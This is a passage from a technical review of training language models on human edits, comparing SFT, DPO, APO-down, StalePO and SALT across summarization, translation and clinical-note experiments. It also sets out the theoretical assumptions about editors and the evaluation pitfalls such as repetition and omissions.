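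The comparison with ranking also favours revision because every model trained on edited pairs had first gone through SFT on the final rewrites, while the ranked-answer model started from plain Llama. SFT alone had no measurable effect, but it could still have prepared the model for preference training by making the rewrites more likely, as in OPA-DPO. Running SFT on the winning answers before training on the ranked pairs would have made the comparison fairer.

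Comparisons among the edited pairs are safer because the pairs share a starting point. Training on a sample of 277 steps worked better than training on 277 first edits, although both sets consist of single-fault corrections. The sampled steps cover faults throughout the answers, which gives the policy more variety. Position could also matter, because a first edit tends to leave a long stretch of unchanged text after it, and preference training can raise the probability of those words in one response and lower it in the other.

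CH-Wang and colleagues chose the loss for each kind of pair on validation data. APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses but lowers the rejected one more, worked best for all the edited pairs, and DPO worked best for the ranked ones. On stepwise pairs, DPO could degenerate catastrophically. Stepwise pairs also include partly corrected responses, which can contradict themselves. If the first step corrects only the year in Sample A, the policy learns to prefer a self-contradictory response to a consistently wrong one, at least until the next pair corrects this.

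### Imitation, preference training or both

Misra and colleagues had far more edits, but from simulated users. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote summaries and emails, and Qwen3 32B edited them to fit hidden preferences, such as brief bullet points, that varied with the type of source document. A thorough editor applied every preference for a document, while a partial editor applied a random selection of them each time. Each editor supplied 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails, and the researchers trained Llama separately on each of the four sets.

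In the test, the thorough editor revised the trained model's drafts for 200 new documents, whichever editor had supplied the training data. The table shows the average edit cost, which is the number of changes divided by the length of the draft, so 0.2 means one change for every five words.

| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
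|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, the combined loss was by far the best. SFT helped when the training edits were thorough but hardly at all when they were partial, as one would expect from imitating half-finished work. DPO trained on the thorough editor's edits made summaries slightly worse than no training did. The editor's changes to that model's summaries came to 1.08 times the length of the drafts. Changes can exceed a draft's length only if the edited version is longer, so some of the summaries must have been shorter than the editor wanted.

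The order changed for emails. DPO did as well as the combined loss when trained on thorough edits and much better when trained on partial ones, where the combined loss barely improved on the untrained model. Misra and colleagues suggest that the weight on the SFT loss may have been wrong. They chose it by how much probability each trained model gave to 200 held-out edits, which may not predict how much editing a model's own drafts will need. When Llama 3.3 70B did the test editing, most of these results held, but the combined loss did clearly better than DPO on emails after training on thorough edits (0.24 against 0.30).

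The last row of the table describes a way to avoid choosing in advance. A bandit algorithm, which balances trying each option against using the one that has worked best, picks one of the three trained policies for every new document. It selects the policy with the lowest value of

average cost so far − a √(log t / n)

where t is the number of documents so far, n is how often the algorithm has used that policy, and a sets how much it explores. A rarely used policy gets a large bonus and therefore another chance.

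The bandit reduces the risk of committing to a bad policy, but it sometimes uses worse policies as a result. By the averages in the table, its largest gap to the best method was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the combined loss. Misra and colleagues report much closer worst gaps, 0.159 and 0.161, probably because they took the worst setting in each run before averaging. On emails after thorough edits, the bandit's cost of 0.42 was no lower than that of the worst policy it could choose. With 200 documents and three runs, some of these differences are noise.

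### What the theory assumes about editors

Misra and colleagues also offer a theory of why partial edits hurt SFT more than DPO. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that an editor turns draft y into y′. As in the derivation of DPO, π* is the best policy that stays reasonably close to the starting model, with low editing cost taking the place of high reward. The main assumption, called the balance equation, is

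q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

If π* gives one response ten times the probability of another, the editor is ten times as likely to change the worse response into the better one as to do the reverse. Edited pairs therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model, which justifies using DPO on them even though the policy sampled only one response in each pair.

The theory further assumes that, whatever the draft, the editor has at least a probability γ of producing the single best response. Write q∘π for the distribution of edited responses when the drafts come from π. The contraction lemma then states that

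‖q∘π − π*‖ ≤ (1 − γ) ‖π − π*‖

The bars denote total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. The distance ranges from 0 to 1.

The proof first shows that editing drafts from π* leaves their distribution unchanged, because balance makes the edits in each direction cancel. When the drafts come from any other policy, a share γ of the editor's output is the best response regardless of the draft, so only the remaining 1 − γ can preserve a difference from π*. If the starting policy is at distance 0.5 from π*, the distance after editing is at most 0.1 with γ = 0.8 and at most 0.45 with γ = 0.1.

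SFT learns the distribution of edited responses, so collecting more edits can't improve its guarantee beyond that distance. Repeating the process, with the editor revising new drafts from the trained policy, lowers the limit from 0.1 to 0.02 for the better editor. The weaker editor would need ten rounds to lower its limit from 0.5 to about 0.17.

The guarantee for DPO has no such floor, which is consistent with its better results with partial edits. It requires the training pairs to cover the relevant responses, and the number of pairs needed grows very fast when the policy has to move far. With β at 0.1 and everything else fixed, raising the largest permitted gain in log-probability from 10 to 50 nats multiplies that number by about five million. This is a worst-case bound, but it means the theorem guarantees little for improbable corrections. A third theorem covers reinforcement learning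 on predicted editing cost. This method works best when the cost is simple to predict and π* is not too far from the starting policy. The experiments did not include this method.

Real editors fit these assumptions poorly. Balance requires edits in both directions. If π* favours 1889 over 1899 by 99 to 1 and an editor corrects 80% of wrong dates, that editor must put the wrong date into about 0.8% of correct drafts. An editor who never did so would break the equation, because π* always leaves some probability on 1899. Editors might occasionally make this mistake, but many of their habits run only one way. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often turn long paragraphs into lists, sort information under new headings and delete boilerplate. Few of them would add boilerplate to a draft that lacked it.

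Misra and colleagues give an example of an editor who satisfies the assumptions but ignores the draft. With five possible responses and γ = 0.8, this editor produces the best response 84% of the time and each of the others 4% of the time, even if the draft was already perfect.

What human editors write depends heavily on the draft. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 24,220 English-to-Hindi translations, produced by an older system and corrected by people for Amazon. The corrected version was closer in wording to the older system's draft in 55% of cases, and to a newer model's translation in 24%. Starting from a draft does not always lower quality. *Post-editese* (2019) cites one study in which readers preferred fresh human translations to corrected machine ones by 63% to 37%, and another in which 49% preferred the corrected versions and 42% the fresh ones.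 But an editor who keeps most of a draft will almost never turn a poor page into the one best page, so γ is close to zero for long texts. The lemma then guarantees almost no progress, although actual edits may still help a great deal.

A weaker assumption suits real users better. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, require only that a correction close some fraction α of the gap between the draft and the best response, and they allow exceptions:

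U(edited) − U(draft) ≥ α [U(best) − U(draft)] − ξ

U is the value of a response to the user, and ξ is the amount by which a particular correction falls short. The algorithm's average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, down to a floor of the average ξ divided by α. Careless corrections therefore raise this floor more when α, the usual improvement, is small.

They checked the assumption on web searches by 16 students. Moving the results that a student had clicked to the top improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%. This evidence comes from real users, but their guarantee applies to simple linear models, and clicking a search result is very different from correcting a report.

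### Edits from professional work

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* used corrections that translators had made to other systems' output. The German data came from Wikipedia articles and the Russian data from Microsoft Office. The researchers trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, with SFT on the corrected translations, with IPO on pairs of corrected and uncorrected translations, and with combinations of the two. The table shows quality scores from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic metric. It also shows how often the trained model gave the corrected translation a higher average log-probability per token than the uncorrected one.

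| Training | German quality | Russian quality | German: correction more likely | Russian: correction more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| Both losses together | 97.5 | 93.7 | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| SFT, then both losses | 97.6 | 94.8 | 69.3% | 68.4% |

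SFT brought the model roughly to the level of the human corrections, which scored 97.0 in German and 93.8 in Russian, and preference training after SFT improved it slightly more. IPO alone failed in Russian because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text. The model first had to learn the task, which it could not do from a loss that only separates two translations.

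SFT has the opposite weakness, in that it also made the uncorrected translations more likely. The model never trained on them, but they share most of their words with the corrections. In Russian, their likelihood rose more than that of the corrections. More than half of the Russian "corrections" were identical to the uncorrected translations, which probably made the contrast harder to learn. Even the best German model assigned a higher probability to the uncorrected translation than to the correction in 30% of cases.

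All the quality scores are automatic, and the researchers used a smaller version of the same metric to decide when to stop training. SFT followed by preference training also scored better on MetricX, a separate metric.

Dhaipule and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the model, GPT-OSS 120B, was already better than the corrections, which fixed an older system's output. Their StalePO method extends APO-down with an anchor that penalizes the policy when its own original answer becomes less likely, and with a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved at every token. The table gives changes from the untrained model in English-to-Hindi translation. BLEU measures word overlap with the human corrections. The other columns give percentage-point changes on checks by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a translation passes overall only if it passes all seven checks.

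| Training | BLEU | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +8.4 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | +1.7 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| APO-down | +1.5 | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| APO-down with anchor | +3.6 | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | −1.0 | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |

A developer who relied on BLEU would have chosen SFT over StalePO. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments confirmed StalePO's overall gain (13.8 points) and its loss of accuracy (3.5 points). Most of that loss came from short untranslated passages. The company's style guide asks for everyday borrowed words, such as "enter" written in Hindi script, but the human corrections often used formal ones. Lowering the probability of both the original and corrected translations moves the policy away from the formal words they share. StalePO may therefore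 have gained as much from avoiding the editors' wording as from learning their corrections.

These results come from one training run per method. Oddly, an anchor meant to hold the policy in place made APO-down change its behaviour much more. In English-to-Turkish translation, with unfiltered corrections, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2, but no human checked those results. Dhaipule and colleagues recommend imitation when the corrections are better than what the model writes.

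The third set of professional edits comes from clinical notes. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) trained on 1,279 short summaries of doctor–patient conversations that physicians and scribes had corrected in their normal work. The corrections changed only about 6% of the tokens. The paper's method, SALT, aligns each draft with its correction. Words that the editor kept or added get the ordinary SFT loss, −log p. Words that the editor removed get −log(1 − p), which lowers their probability. Unlike the penalty in FIGA, this one has a gradient that shrinks as the word becomes unlikely.

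Yao and colleagues compared SALT with SFT and DPO on GPT-2, an old and very small model. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the corrected summaries, SALT scored 39.4, SFT 38.1, and DPO 37.9 or 37.2 depending on β. They attribute DPO's lower scores to the fact that it penalizes the whole rejected summary, most of which was fine. The differences are small, and given the StalePO results, word overlap with the corrections is weak evidence of quality.

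### Damage that the scores can miss

Each of these studies relied on a main score that could improve while something else got worse. The simplest extra check is to record the log-probabilities of the draft and the correction separately, before and after training, on held-out pairs. In the German translations, IPO made both versions less likely on average and SFT made both more likely, yet quality rose in both cases. SFT may have had the same problem in the GPT-2 experiment, where the corrected summary gained more log-probability than the draft in only 37% of pairs, although summaries that the clinicians left unchanged would also lower that figure.

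A fall in the correction's probability is a warning if an expert has verified the correction and the policy should write it. The fall may be intended when the correction is a patched version of an old system's output, and in that case the probability to watch is that of the policy's own good answers. Dhaipule and colleagues tracked this probability during training. Under APO-down without the anchor, it fell steadily while the average quality scores barely changed.

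Measuring the probability of existing text does not detect **repetition**, because loops develop in text that the policy writes itself. Misra and colleagues selected their models by the probability of held-out edits, and both DPO and the combined loss still produced models that tended to repeat themselves until they reached the 1,000-token limit. For every method, the researchers cut off each output once it had repeated 200 consecutive characters, and they calculated the costs in their table from the trimmed text. Without that filter, a user would have had to delete the rest, so the combined loss's 0.21 is too favourable a figure for the model on its own. Counting how many untrimmed answers loop or hit the length limit would show how often the problem occurs without the filter.

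Editing cost can also fail to reflect missing content. Suppose the policy learns to answer the Eiffel Tower question with "It was finished in 1889." An editor who adds "It is 330 metres tall." makes five changes to a five-word draft, so the editing cost is 1. If the editor doesn't notice that the height is missing, the cost is 0. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to recognize what isn't there. An overlooked omission can therefore remain in the chosen response used for training, and can later let an incomplete answer pass the test.

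Yao and colleagues count which words a trained model reuses from the draft and from the correction. When they trained only on the drafts, with the penalty on removed words, the model repeated 17% fewer of the removed words than after SFT, but it also used 18% fewer of the words that clinicians had added. A score for avoided mistakes would have shown the first change but not the second. For factual answers, a developer could list the points a complete answer needs and count how many the model still includes after training.

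The remaining check is how well the models perform on **work that nobody edited**. The span-marking, user-edits and translation experiments tested their models on the same kind of task they had trained on. Yao and colleagues also tested their summarization model on the original dataset, which they had used to train it before training it on any edits. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores on the original and edited datasets. "Replay" means adding one original example for every two edited ones.

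| Training on edits | Edited summaries | Original dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1 |
| SFT | 57.8 | 34.3 |
| SALT | 58.4 | 34.8 |
| SFT with replay | 59.6 | 35.6 |
| SALT with replay | 60.4 | 36.3 |

SFT on the edits lowered the score on the original data by 1.8 points. Replay recovered most of this drop and improved results on the edited summaries more than SALT's penalty did. In the last row, SALT also treats the original human-written summaries as if they were corrections of the model's drafts, which eliminated the drop. Both datasets contain clinical summaries, so even this test gives little evidence about unrelated skills.

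Side effects can also appear within the trained task. In one failure that Misra and colleagues show, the policy had learned to write some summaries as questions and answers, and then used that format for a document whose editor wanted foreshadowing and emojis. Such a mistake is hard to see in the average cost, but separate scores for each type of document would reveal it.
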